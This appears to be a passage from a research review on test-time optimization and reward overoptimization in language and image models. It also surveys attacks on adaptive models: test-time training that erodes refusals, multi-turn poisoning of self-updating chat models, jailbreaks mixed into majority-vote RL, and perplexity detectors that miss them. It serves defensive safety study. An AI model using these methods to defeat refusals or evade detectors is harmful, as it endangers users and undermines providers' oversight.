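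Removing this noise improved results in all 25 tests on longer replies, even though the corrected vector points in almost the same direction as the original and moves activations almost as far. The sharp part makes up only 1% to 5% of a typical vector's squared length. Without steering, Qwen refused 78% of harmful requests. A vector meant to strengthen refusal lowered that rate to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer, while the corrected version raised it to between 88% and 98%.

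These results support one half of the adversarial diagnosis, that small parts of a change can do most of the damage, but they don't show that an optimizer finds those parts. There is reason to expect that it does, because the gradient and the main part of the Hessian both depend on how strongly each activation affects the output. A gradient step will therefore tend to favour the directions that affect the output most, and a per-input optimizer might put a larger share of its movement into sharp directions than an averaged steering vector does. Azizi and colleagues could test this with little more than their existing code by computing the share of each update that lies along sharp directions.

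### Which predictions hold up

Random steering made models less safe without any score or search, so a flawed score and adversarial search can't account for all the harm that comes from changing activations. This is some evidence for the off-distribution diagnosis. But nobody has compared random steps with an optimizer's steps of equal length while keeping the score from choosing the answer. GradCuit's random version doesn't match the optimizer's step length, and it still lets the score choose the answer.

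LatentSeek's large gain with an exact checker is consistent with the flawed-score prediction, but also with the other two. Measuring damage to qualities the checker ignores would help tell them apart, for example by testing whether a model optimized for correct answers still refuses harmful requests.

No experiment on per-input optimization of a language model has tracked two independent scorers as the search continues. The closest evidence comes from work on training, which suggests that two of the diagnoses can both be correct for the same failure. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used GPT-4 to identify answers that had exploited a reward model. These answers were outliers in the reward model's own activations, measured by Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to directions in which ordinary answers vary little. The score was flawed because the scoring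 network had received unfamiliar input. In such cases, keeping the scoring network's activations near normal would also reduce the harm, contrary to the table's prediction for a flawed score.

There is little evidence on the effect of taking more steps. GradCuit stops after ten updates. When Yu and colleagues varied its step size between 0.4 and 1.6 times the usual value, accuracy on MATH-500 stayed between 51.4% and 53.8%, with no sign of a rise and fall. But we can infer little from this fourfold range about what would happen after fifty or a hundred steps. The LTPO failure that Ye and colleagues reported is closer to a test, but it involves only one question and again doesn't separate the effect of moving the activations from the effect of selection.

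In two separate studies, removing a small component from a steering vector restored much of the lost safety. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that harm simply grows with how far activations move, because removing a small component barely changes that distance. The result is compatible with versions of the off-distribution diagnosis based on how later layers respond to a change, like the one Liu and Chen tested.

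A decisive experiment would compare four versions of the same optimizer. Two would follow the gradient, and two would take random steps of the same length. In each pair, one version would use the score to choose the answer, and the other would always return the answer after a fixed number of steps. Researchers would need to count right answers that became wrong and refusals that became harmful replies, because average accuracy doesn't show either. If following the gradient did harm even without selection and random steps did not, they could repeat the run with an accurate score to find out whether the harm came from a flawed score or an adversarial perturbation.

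## Do limits on the optimizer prevent the failures?

Developers can restrain the optimizer without first settling which diagnosis is right. If the score is flawed, they can keep answers close to those on which it is reliable. If the failures are adversarial, developers can rule out the many small, meaningless changes that raise the score. If the failures come from unfamiliar activations, developers can keep activations near ordinary ones. Besides stopping early, which HedgeTune tries to time, researchers have proposed penalizing departures from the original model, searching a smaller space, and sampling answers instead of looking for the highest-scoring one. Much of the evidence comes from image generators, where researchers often check the results with scores that the optimizer never used.

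### A penalty for departing from the original model

Let π(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, and let p(y) be the probability after optimization. With a KL penalty, the optimizer looks for the p that maximizes

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log[p(y)/π(y)]

where r is the score and β is the price of each unit of departure. To solve this, define a new distribution

p*(y) = π(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

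where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log[p*(y)/π(y)] + β log Z. Putting this into the first formula leaves

J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best p is p*, the original distribution multiplied by exp(r/β). This is the reweighting from the three-answer example, with β = 1/b.

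The solution still favours any answer that the score overrates, but the penalty ensures that an answer the original model never gives still has zero probability. When scores have a limited range, the penalty also limits how much more probable any answer can become. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.2, no answer can become more than exp(5), or about 148, times as probable as before, so a one-in-a-million answer reaches at most about one in 6,700. With β at 0.005, the limit is exp(200), which is too large to offer any protection.

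Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, use the formula in reverse. If a developer has trained a small image model with a KL penalty, the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the original's equals r/β plus a constant. At each step, their method adds the difference between the two small models' predictions to a larger model's prediction, so it doesn't need to compute the reward while making an image. They argue that steering by a reward alone lacks the penalty and leads to overoptimization, whereas this difference already includes the penalty. Raising the strength setting w weakens this protection, because the target becomes π exp(w r/β) and doubling w has the same effect as halving β.

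### Rare answers with enormous scores

The cap disappears when scores have no upper limit. Suppose the original model gives some answer once in a million times and the score overrates it by 10,000. Raising its probability to one in a thousand costs

0.001 × log(1,000) + 0.999 × log(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.006 nats

of KL divergence (the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms), yet it lifts the mean score by 10. The penalty would outweigh this gain only if β were above about 1,700, and a penalty that heavy would also suppress most useful changes.

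Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the mean score can be raised by any amount with as little KL divergence from the original model as desired, provided that the original model's scores are heavy-tailed. Heavy-tailed means that the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. They pick a threshold t and raise the chance of scoring above it to c/t, which raises the mean by at least about c. The resulting KL divergence is roughly (c/t) × log(1/P), where P is the original chance of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls toward zero as the threshold rises. The table gives the divergence in nats for c = 10.

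| Threshold t | New chance of scoring above t | Cost with a heavy tail, P = 1/t³ | Cost with a thin tail, P = exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

In the bottom row, 99.999% of answers score below the threshold, much as they did before, so users gain nothing while the mean score climbs. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, where the catastrophe is mainly the lost benefit. Whether it also does harm depends on what the rare answer is. In the one-in-a-million example, a service that handles a million questions a day would go from giving that answer about once a day to about a thousand times a day. An optimizer would not necessarily reach such a solution, and Kwa and colleagues think other outcomes of training are more likely.

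The penalty works much better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. If the score is quality V plus error X, then exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), so the reweighting acts on quality exactly as it would with an accurate score. Kwa and colleagues show that, under these conditions, expected quality rises without limit as β shrinks if quality has no upper limit.

Independence is the weak point. In one of their examples, quality follows a normal distribution, and the score makes large errors on answers within one standard deviation of average quality and none on the rest. Nearly all the very highest scores then belong to middling answers, so selecting for even higher scores stops helping. (They put the limit at average quality. A direct calculation puts it one standard deviation higher, but their point stands.)

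Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found mostly light tails, with one ambiguous result on random text. They also ran a gradient-based search for token strings that Starling 7B, the larger of the two, would score highly. The best string had a reward of 2.24, but its log-probability under the language model was about −1,340. Using that string for 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by less than 0.03. A KL penalty is therefore very effective against gibberish of this kind. If tails are generally this light, something else must cause the decline measured in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and Kwa and colleagues suspect errors that depend on quality.

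This search covered only token strings. A network like Pref-CTRL's scores activations directly, and the optimizer can set activations to values that no string produces. Nobody has measured how heavy-tailed the scores are for such activations.

Developers can also rule out enormous scores by bounding them, as LatentSeek does, but a bound can introduce a new flaw. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose clipped rewards give it no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

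### A limit in one space may not bind another

A penalty restricts only the quantity it measures. For example, Direct Noise Optimization (DNO) takes gradient steps on the random noise that a diffusion model turns into an image, and it penalizes improbable noise. But *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) shows that two almost identical noise vectors can produce very different images. In one of its experiments, while optimizing an aesthetic score for a prompt that asked for a fly, DNO returned an attractive picture with no fly in it. In another, the score rewarded darkness, and DNO produced almost completely black images that lost the white cat in the prompt.

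Zhai and colleagues moved the penalty to the images themselves. They estimated the KL divergence between the model's outputs from the original noise and from the adjusted noise, and subtracted a multiple of it from the reward. People preferred the resulting images in 80.3% of comparisons with methods such as DNO. Swapping the two noise vectors reverses the estimate's sign, so it is not a true KL divergence. These preferences are therefore better evidence for penalizing outputs in general than for this formula.

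In a language model, the usual penalty applies to the probabilities of the output text and doesn't directly limit the activations. For example, the optimizer can move an activation any distance in a direction that the later layers ignore without increasing the penalty. This is harmless when only the text matters, but it may not be when a scoring network or safety monitor uses the same activation, because the change could alter the score or the monitor's output. A penalty on the next token alone also doesn't limit how the change affects later tokens.

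Conversely, a model can behave harmfully while its activations look normal. Keeping activations close to ordinary ones therefore cannot guarantee a safe answer, and off-distribution activations cannot explain every failure.

### A smaller search space

Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*, restrict what the optimizer can change. Image generators commonly predict the noise in an unfinished image twice, once with the user's prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and then exaggerate the difference:

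prediction = ε(∅) + s × (ε(c) − ε(∅))

where s is usually greater than one. Their method leaves the image and its noise alone and adjusts the embedding of the empty prompt, called the null text. At every denoising step, the software estimates the finished image, scores it, and moves the embedding along the gradient.

They argue that image latents (the compressed form in which these models process pictures) and noise are unstructured spaces. Most directions in them correspond to nothing a person would recognize, so an optimizer can raise a score with meaningless patterns. Directions in a text embedding tend to correspond to meanings, so moving along them should change the picture in a coherent way. The reasoning behind steering along an activation manifold is similar. This argument also answers the adversarial diagnosis, because adversarial perturbations of images usually work through meaningless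 patterns.

Changing the text embedding can produce a narrower range of effects than changing the latent, even though the embedding contains more numbers. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model used for the main tests, a text embedding has 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers and the latent of a standard image has 16,384.

The table gives results from optimizing PickScore, a learned model of human preferences. The other columns are scores that the optimizer didn't use. DAS is a sampling method, described below.

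| Method | PickScore (optimized) | HPSv2 | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.218 | 0.279 | 5.23 | 0.34 |
| DNO | 0.289 | 0.290 | 5.08 | 0.40 |
| DAS | 0.258 | 0.289 | 5.38 | 0.87 |
| Null-text embedding | 0.315 | 0.294 | 5.43 | 0.95 |

The null-text method raised its target the most and did best on every other score. DNO raised the target nearly as much, but its aesthetic score fell below that of the unoptimized images. Because HPSv2 and ImageReward are also learned models of human preferences, they may share some of PickScore's errors. In a separate comparison that left out unoptimized images, 16 people ranked images from the three methods and put the null-text image first 42% of the time, compared with 31% for DNO and 27% for DAS.

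These results don't isolate the effect of the search space, because the method also includes a KL penalty and, at each step, draws three candidates and keeps the one with the highest reward. When Kim and colleagues optimized HPSv2 with one candidate per step instead of three, ImageReward fell from 0.74 to 0.59, so part of the advantage on scores that weren't optimized comes from selection. Running the same penalty and selection on image latents would have been a cleaner test.

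They also optimized for a small JPEG file. The null-text method cut the average size from 81 to 34 kilobytes, while ImageReward fell from 0.34 to −0.89. DNO reached 30 kilobytes and an ImageReward of −1.54. The null-text method's structured space reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. Restricting an optimizer to meaningful changes can't help much when one of those changes exploits the score. Making a picture plain and empty, for example, is a meaningful change that also shrinks the file.

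Keeping the search space small protects a language model's short answers least, as Fort's "turtle" example suggests. Such an answer can still decide a whole question when it is a "yes" or "no".

### Sampling instead of maximizing

Even with a KL penalty, how often the software returns an overrated answer depends on whether it samples from the reweighted distribution p* or picks the most probable answer. Suppose p* gives one overrated answer a probability of 10% and spreads the other 90% evenly over 900 decent answers. Sampling returns the overrated answer one time in ten, but picking the most probable answer returns it every time, because each of the others has a probability of only 0.1%. ∇-Reasoner's loss, which includes a likelihood term, is also lowest at the overrated answer.

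Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, built a method around this difference, called Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS). It develops several unfinished images, called particles, in parallel. At each denoising step, the software

- nudges every particle along the gradient of its predicted reward and adds fresh noise;
- gives each particle a weight, which is higher when the predicted reward has improved and when the original model would have been likely to make the same move;
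- draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so that good ones multiply and poor ones die out.

With enough particles, the finished images follow p*. Predictions of the finished image are poor while the image is still mostly noise, so DAS starts with no influence from the reward and gradually raises that influence to full strength, a technique called tempering.

In the test with the clearest numbers, each method was limited to 1,024 aesthetic ratings and had to learn a stand-in for the aesthetic score from them. SEIKO, the competing method, fine-tunes the image generator by gradient steps on the stand-in, with a KL penalty. "UCB" and "Bootstrap" are two ways of allowing for uncertainty in the stand-in.

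| Method | Aesthetic score (optimized) | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Variety of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO-UCB | 6.88 | 0.25 | −0.31 | 0.51 |
| DAS-UCB | 6.77 | 0.28 | 1.25 | 0.66 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | 6.51 | 0.25 | −1.01 | 0.49 |
| DAS-Bootstrap | 6.73 | 0.28 | 1.27 | 0.65 |

The two UCB methods reached nearly the same aesthetic score but very different ImageReward scores, so a high target score doesn't have to mean low scores on everything else. But SEIKO changes the model's weights, so this comparison doesn't show how DAS would perform against a maximizer that adjusts each image separately. The null-text comparison above includes such a maximizer, DNO, which reached a higher PickScore than DAS but less than half of DAS's ImageReward.

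SEIKO's results also show that a KL penalty can fail in practice without a heavy tail. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the divergence. Training minimizes KL(p ‖ p*), which penalizes a model heavily for producing images that are improbable under p* but only mildly for omitting images that are probable under p*. A model that can't match p* exactly may therefore cover only a few of p*'s peaks.

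Sampling isn't enough by itself either. Without tempering, a version with 32 particles still overoptimized and ended with a low ImageReward, while 4 or 8 particles with tempering did well on both scores. Tempering also kept the unfinished images closer to what the model normally produces, so the gain could come partly from avoiding unfamiliar inputs. Even perfect sampling would reproduce every flaw in p*.

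### Nudging a language model at uncertain points

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, apply tight limits to optimization in a language model. Their method, GGRO, lets the model write normally until the entropy of its next-token probabilities passes a threshold, which indicates uncertainty about how to continue. The software then computes the gradient of a reward model's score with respect to the tokens and inserts the single token that should raise the score most according to the gradient. (The published formula has the opposite sign, which looks like a mistake because rewards rose in the tests.) The model then writes normally until entropy next passes the threshold. For each segment, the software repeats this process to generate fewer than ten candidates and keeps the one with the highest reward.

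The optimizer can therefore add only ordinary tokens, and only in a few places. At the threshold that Lin and Zhang recommend for safety, inserted tokens make up about 10% of the text. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent. In the attacks, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply to a harmful request, so that the reply seems to have started to comply. SEA, an earlier method, adjusts the logits with noisy gradient steps and then samples from them.

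| Method | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused | ARC-Challenge accuracy | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 54.0 | 6.0 | 84.0 | 44.1 |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3 | 0.4 | 92.8 | 52.5 |
| SEA | 42.2 | 2.0 | 87.8 | 49.9 |
| GGRO | 26.2 | 3.6 | 94.3 | 54.0 |

GGRO roughly halved the attack success rate. It beat best-of-64 by 8 points on the attacks but by only 1.5 on each of the two question-answering benchmarks. With a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, the attack success rate fell only from 67.8% to 59.4%. SEA lowered that model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 39.5% to 30.7%. Lin and Zhang attribute SEA's incoherent text to its direct changes to the logits. If they are right, a less restricted search did more harm in this case.

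Removing the gradient, so that the software only chose among ordinary continuations, raised attack success from 26.0% to 38.0%. Choosing each inserted token at random in proportion to its gradient-based probability also did worse than taking the top one, with 29.7% attack success and a 6-point drop on ARC-Challenge. Adding randomness is therefore not a remedy by itself. This doesn't contradict the results for DAS, because the probabilities in this test came from a noisy gradient and left out the language model's own probability for each token.

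Tighter limits can also weaken protection against attacks. When Lin and Zhang raised the entropy threshold until inserted tokens made up 6% of the text, attacks succeeded on 38% of the first 100 harmful prompts, compared with 26% at the recommended setting.

They also tested whether more computation leads to overoptimization. On MMLU-Pro's validation questions, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N increased from 2 to 48, while its reward kept rising. GGRO's accuracy rose steadily as the number of candidates per segment increased from one to eight. This is encouraging, but the validation set has only 70 questions, so one answer changes accuracy by 1.4 points. GGRO's reward also rose only moderately before levelling off, so it may never have reached the rewards at which best-of-N's accuracy fell. Comparing the two methods' accuracy at equal rewards would show whether GGRO's gradient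 makes it less vulnerable to a flawed score or whether its reward just levels off sooner.

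## What outsiders can do to a model that adapts to their input

A limit on the optimizer protects users only if an attacker can't change it. In most of the methods described so far, the developer chooses the score and the number of steps, the software discards the changes afterwards, and the user supplies only a question. Other adaptive systems let outsiders control more of this process, and the damage an attacker can do depends mostly on which parts they control.

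| Part of the loop | Who usually controls it | What it allows an outsider to do |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The user, or the writer of a document the user pastes in | Choose the text the model adapts to |
| Adaptation data | The developer, or the user on some services | Train the model toward harmful replies before it answers |
| Score | The developer | Choose what the optimizer looks for, or add terms that hide an attack |
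| Number of steps | The developer, or the user on some services | Stop where an attack works best |
| Persistence of changes | The developer | Spread an attack over several messages, or affect other users of the same model |
| Activations | Whoever runs the model | Set the internal state directly, without relying on the developer's optimizer |

Most of the measurements come from systems that change weights, because researchers have barely studied attacks on methods that optimize only activations.

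### Test-time training and harmful requests

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, gave 50 harmful requests to seven open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Before each request, the software trained the model for up to ten steps, and it reset the weights after the reply. The researchers sampled ten replies per request and counted a request as fulfilled if at least one reply was harmful. They ran three versions, which give the attacker increasing control:

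- **Request only:** the model trains to predict the words of the request itself, with no disguise and no other data.
- **Harmful examples:** the attacker supplies a few other harmful requests, each with the beginning of a compliant reply.
- **Chosen opening:** the attacker supplies the beginning of a compliant reply to the request itself.

Training on the request alone raised the average share of requests fulfilled from 4% to 17%. It had little effect on the largest models. Llama 3 70B rose from 4% to 8%, a difference of two requests, and Qwen3 32B stayed at 2%. Antonelli and colleagues adapted these models' training settings from smaller models, so they caution that better settings might have had more effect. The average reached 95% with harmful examples and 93% with a chosen opening.

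These averages are for updates to a small add-on to the weights, and they use the number of steps that worked best for each model. Averaging the published results at a fixed number of steps gives different numbers, especially for the first version.

| Training steps | Request only | Harmful examples | Chosen opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 1 | 13% | 43% | 54% |
| 2 | 10% | 75% | 81% |
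| 5 | 7% | 95% | 89% |
| 10 | 6% | 90% | 89% |
| Best number for each model | 17% | 95% | 93% |

An attacker who controls only the request would therefore get 17% only if the provider happened to use the worst number of steps for each model. Picking the highest of four noisy results also inflates the average somewhat. When the attacker supplies the data, the rates hardly depend on the number of steps once there are at least five.

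Antonelli and colleagues tested whether the harmful examples would work without any training by putting them in the prompt as earlier turns of a conversation. The seven models fulfilled 11% of the requests on average, and five fulfilled none, so the weight updates account for most of the effect.

They also ran the attacks through a commercial fine-tuning service, because no provider offered one for test-time training. GPT-OSS 120B fulfilled 98% to 100% of the requests after ten steps of training on attacker-supplied data, and none after training on the request alone. Model size therefore offers little protection when outsiders can choose the training data.

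The updates seem to make some models more compliant in general. Qwen3 8B's refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 12.8% to 0.1% after training on harmful examples. The paper describes such declines as consistent, but its results include exceptions, such as Llama 3 8B, whose refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 30% to 58% in one version of the same attack.

### Attackers can overoptimize too

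More steps sometimes made the attack less successful because the attacker is also optimizing a proxy. The attacker wants a detailed harmful answer, but the training raises the probability of a particular text. After a few steps, the model may overfit to that text and repeat the request, repeat the compliant opening, or write gibberish. In the fine-tuning service, Qwen3 8B fulfilled 56% of requests after five steps on harmful examples but 2% after ten.

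These failures are easy to miss because a broken reply can look like a successful attack. For example, a reply may agree to help and then repeat that agreement until it reaches the length limit. Antonelli and colleagues added 50 such outputs to a set of 300 replies that people had already labelled. A standard judge, Llama 3 70B, classified all 50 as harmful, and its accuracy fell from 91% to 78%.

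The paper reports that standard judges can overestimate attack success by up to 13 points, which equals this fall in accuracy. But the size of the fall depends on how many broken replies are in the test. If the researchers had added 100 instead of 50, and the judge had made the same mistake on all of them, its accuracy would have been 68%.

To avoid counting broken replies as harmful, they had a language model first check whether each reply was a real answer. This check caught all 50 broken replies, while a set of simple rules caught 45. All of the attack rates above include this correction.

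### Detecting attacks by a shift in perplexity

Antonelli and colleagues propose a detector that compares the model before and after an update, so it doesn't need to inspect the user's data. It uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If a model has learned to comply with harmful requests, its perplexity on compliant replies should be lower than before.

The provider keeps a secret set of 100 harmful questions, each with the beginning of a compliant reply. For question i, the software computes

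Dᵢ = perplexity before the update − perplexity after it

and then divides the average of these differences by their standard deviation. If perplexity falls by 20 on average and the standard deviation is 25, the result is 0.8. The provider flags the update if the result exceeds a threshold chosen for that model. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to a consistent fall across many questions than to a large fall on a few.

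On four models, the detector caught every attack that used harmful examples and wrongly flagged at most 2% of harmless updates. Its designers expect it to fail against an attacker who learns or guesses the secret questions, or who adds a training penalty that keeps perplexity on similar questions from changing. Adding the penalty requires some control of the score, so a provider can make this attack harder by fixing the score itself.

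### Updates that last for a conversation

The detector has since failed against an attack, even though the attacker took no steps to evade it. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied a chat service that updates a small add-on after each user message and keeps it until the conversation ends. The service uses Hu and colleagues' method, which updates the add-on to make the user's text more probable. The attacker can only send messages and doesn't know how the service adapts.

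Each test conversation had twelve messages that became gradually more harmful. The model trained on the first eleven, and the researchers judged its reply to the last. They then sent the same messages to a model with frozen weights. The table shows how many of 100 harmful goals each attack achieved with a single reply, and how many it achieved at least once in ten replies.

| Model | One reply, frozen | One reply, adapting | Ten replies, frozen | Ten replies, adapting |
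|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 59 | 72 | 67 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 | 63 | 69 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 31 | 20 | 51 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13 | 23 | 19 | 43 |

Adapting raised the attack's success rate by an average of 13 points with one reply and 22 with ten. On the two Qwen models, the attack often succeeded without any updates, so most of its success came from the conversation. On Llama and Gemma, adapting more than doubled the success rate over ten replies.

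The attack exploits Hu and colleagues' finding that a step that makes a question more probable usually makes its correct answer more probable too. Feng and colleagues apply this across a conversation. If Δφₜ is the update after message t, and y is a reply to the last message, then

change in log p(y) ≈ Σ Δφₜ · ∇ log p(y)

Training on questions close to the harmful request should therefore make the model more likely to give a harmful answer to that request, even though it never trains on such an answer.

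In a test of this explanation, the model answered the attacker's messages but was trained on other text: harmless questions on the same topic, harmful questions on other topics, or unrelated harmless instructions. With each of these, the attack's success rate stayed within 8 points of the frozen model's for one reply and within 11 for ten. The updates apparently help the attacker only when the training text is both harmful and on the same topic as the attack.

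Providers can detect such text with a filter. An existing safety classifier flagged every attack conversation before the final request. Two other attacks whose earlier messages avoided openly harmful requests did not consistently benefit from the updates, so disguising the messages may also remove the advantage an attacker gets from them.

Feng and colleagues tested the perplexity detector on one model, Qwen3 8B, and it flagged none of the successful attacks. A likely reason is that the detector averages over 100 questions on many subjects, while the attacks' updates concentrate on one subject. The updates also train the model on questions rather than on compliant replies, so they may leave the probability of a compliant opening mostly unchanged.

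### Majority votes that reinforce a model's habits

In test-time reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the model's own answers. The model answers each question many times, the software treats the most common final answer as correct, and training makes responses that reach that answer more likely. The updates carry over from question to question, so an attacker who can add questions to the stream can influence how the model answers other users' questions.

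Repeated training on majority votes makes a model's most common answer even more common, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and each round of training multiplies the odds of the more common answer by e, about 2.7. That answer's share rises to 80% after one round, 92% after two and 97% after three.

More votes don't solve this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a question with two possible answers, where the model is right with probability ρ. If ρ is above one half, the chance that m votes produce a wrong majority is at most

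exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

If ρ is below one half, the same expression gives an upper limit on the chance that the majority is *right*. For a model that is right 40% of the time, that limit is 27% with 65 votes and 0.6% with 257. Extra votes make the outcome more stable, but they can't correct an error the model makes more often than not.

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects safety. They mixed jailbreak prompts into a stream of competition mathematics problems and trained five small models on the mixture, using 64 votes per question and no KL penalty. The table shows the percentage of similar jailbreak prompts that succeeded before and after training. The prompts in the third set were tuned to jailbreak Llama 3 8B.

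| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama-specific prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27 → 5 | 41 → 3 | 74 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22 → 10 | 36 → 2 | 82 → 94 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 18 → 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 → 1 | 35 → 16 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 88 |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that training amplifies whichever behavior dominates at the start. Models that mostly refused at first refused more after training, and Qwen2.5 1.5B went from complying with 82% of the Llama-specific prompts to complying with 94%. But the smallest Qwen model doesn't fit this pattern, since its compliance on the same prompts fell from 74% to zero.

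Their explanation for why refusals grow more strongly may also account for this exception. The software uses the end of each reply as its "answer" for the vote. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, while harmful replies end in many different ways. If 45 of 64 replies are harmful but no more than 5 of them end alike, and 15 of the 19 refusals share an ending, refusal wins the vote with 15. Training would then amplify that ending, even though most replies were harmful.

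Adding jailbreak prompts to the stream lowered mathematics accuracy in every case. Training raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy from 24.0% to 37.7% without the prompts, but only to between 32.3% and 36.0% with them, depending on the set of prompts. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 6.5% to 14.0% on mathematics alone, but fell to zero when the stream included the Llama-specific prompts. Based on the training logs, some models appear to have learned to reuse stock phrases. Llama 3.2 1B, for instance, often called a problem a classic and answered 0.

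Harmless additions could also weaken safety. When the researchers mixed in 50 ordinary instructions instead of jailbreaks, the success rate of JailbreakV-28k prompts rose by 2 to 16 points across the five models. They suggest that rewarding a model for following instructions also makes it more likely to follow harmful ones.

An attacker can strengthen the effect by putting a harmful request and a mathematics problem in the same prompt, so that the vote on the mathematics rewards the whole reply. This raised Llama 3 8B's rate on JailbreakV-28k from about 1% to 45%. In two other combinations of model and prompts, the effect was absent or faded during training. Khattar and colleagues tried a filter that gives no reward unless the winning answer is a number. The filter worked against separate jailbreak prompts in the one model they show, but combined prompts got past it because their winning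 answers are numbers.

### How entropy minimization exposes other users

Image classifiers that adapt to a stream of pictures have the longest record of such attacks. Tent, the best-known method, lowers the entropy H of the model's predictions. If the classifier gives class j a probability pⱼ, a small step that lowers the entropy changes that class's logit in proportion to

pⱼ (log pⱼ + H)

This is positive only if pⱼ is greater than exp(−H). With probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, H is 0.90 and exp(−H) is 0.41, so the step raises the first class and lowers the other two. Tent updates parameters that the model uses for every picture, so a step that makes the model more certain about one person's picture can change its answer to someone else's.

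One user can also affect another user's results through batch normalization, a standard component of image classifiers. Batch normalization adjusts each feature the network computes by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. Tent and similar methods calculate both from the current batch of pictures, so an attacker's picture can change how the network processes the others without changing those pictures or any learned weight. Suppose 19 ordinary pictures have feature values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker adds a picture with a value of 10. The batch then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.4. An ordinary picture with a value of 1 now enters the next layer as 0.2 instead of 1.0.

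Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) used both routes in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. When 5% of the pictures in a batch were malicious, they could make the classifier give a chosen picture a wrong label of their choice more than 92% of the time on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially degraded photographs. Their attacker knew the model's current parameters and could see everyone else's pictures. They left out methods that adapt to each picture separately, because those methods avoid the problem by making each prediction independently.

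In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) assumed an attacker with much less information, who couldn't see the model's parameters or outputs. The attacker prepared malicious pictures on a substitute model trained on similar data. Ten such pictures cut one classifier's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. That classifier adapted using Sun and colleagues' rotation task and kept its updates between inputs. None of the four defences they tried worked.

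### Attacks under realistic conditions

Both studies may have overstated the danger. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who knows only the model's original weights, can't see other users' pictures, and has to attack while ordinary pictures are also arriving. Every query counts toward the attacker's budget. The table gives error rates on other users' pictures when the 2023 attacks are modified to follow these rules. The pictures come from CIFAR-10-C, a set of small degraded images. Without adaptation, the classifier's error rate is 43.8%.

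| Adaptation method | No attack | Wu and colleagues' attack | Cong and colleagues' attack | Su and colleagues' stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7% | 26.0% | 33.8% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 23.4% | 45.2% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 18.8% | 19.1% |

The older attacks did little damage under these rules, except to Tent and, to a lesser extent, EATA. Su and colleagues also designed two new attacks, and the stronger one left Tent's users far worse off than with no adaptation. Tent, which uses plain entropy minimization, was the most vulnerable method. EATA and SAR ignore pictures the model is very uncertain about, while CoTTA and ROID average the weights over many updates, so a single bad batch has less influence. Even under the strongest attack shown, users of CoTTA and ROID were much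 better off than with a fixed model.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, show that a more selective attack can go unnoticed in average error rates. Their attacker makes the classifier mislabel only pictures that contain a particular mark, such as a patch on an object in front of a camera. Like Su and colleagues' attacker, theirs knows only the original model and can't see other users' pictures, but the malicious pictures must be in the same batch as the marked ones.

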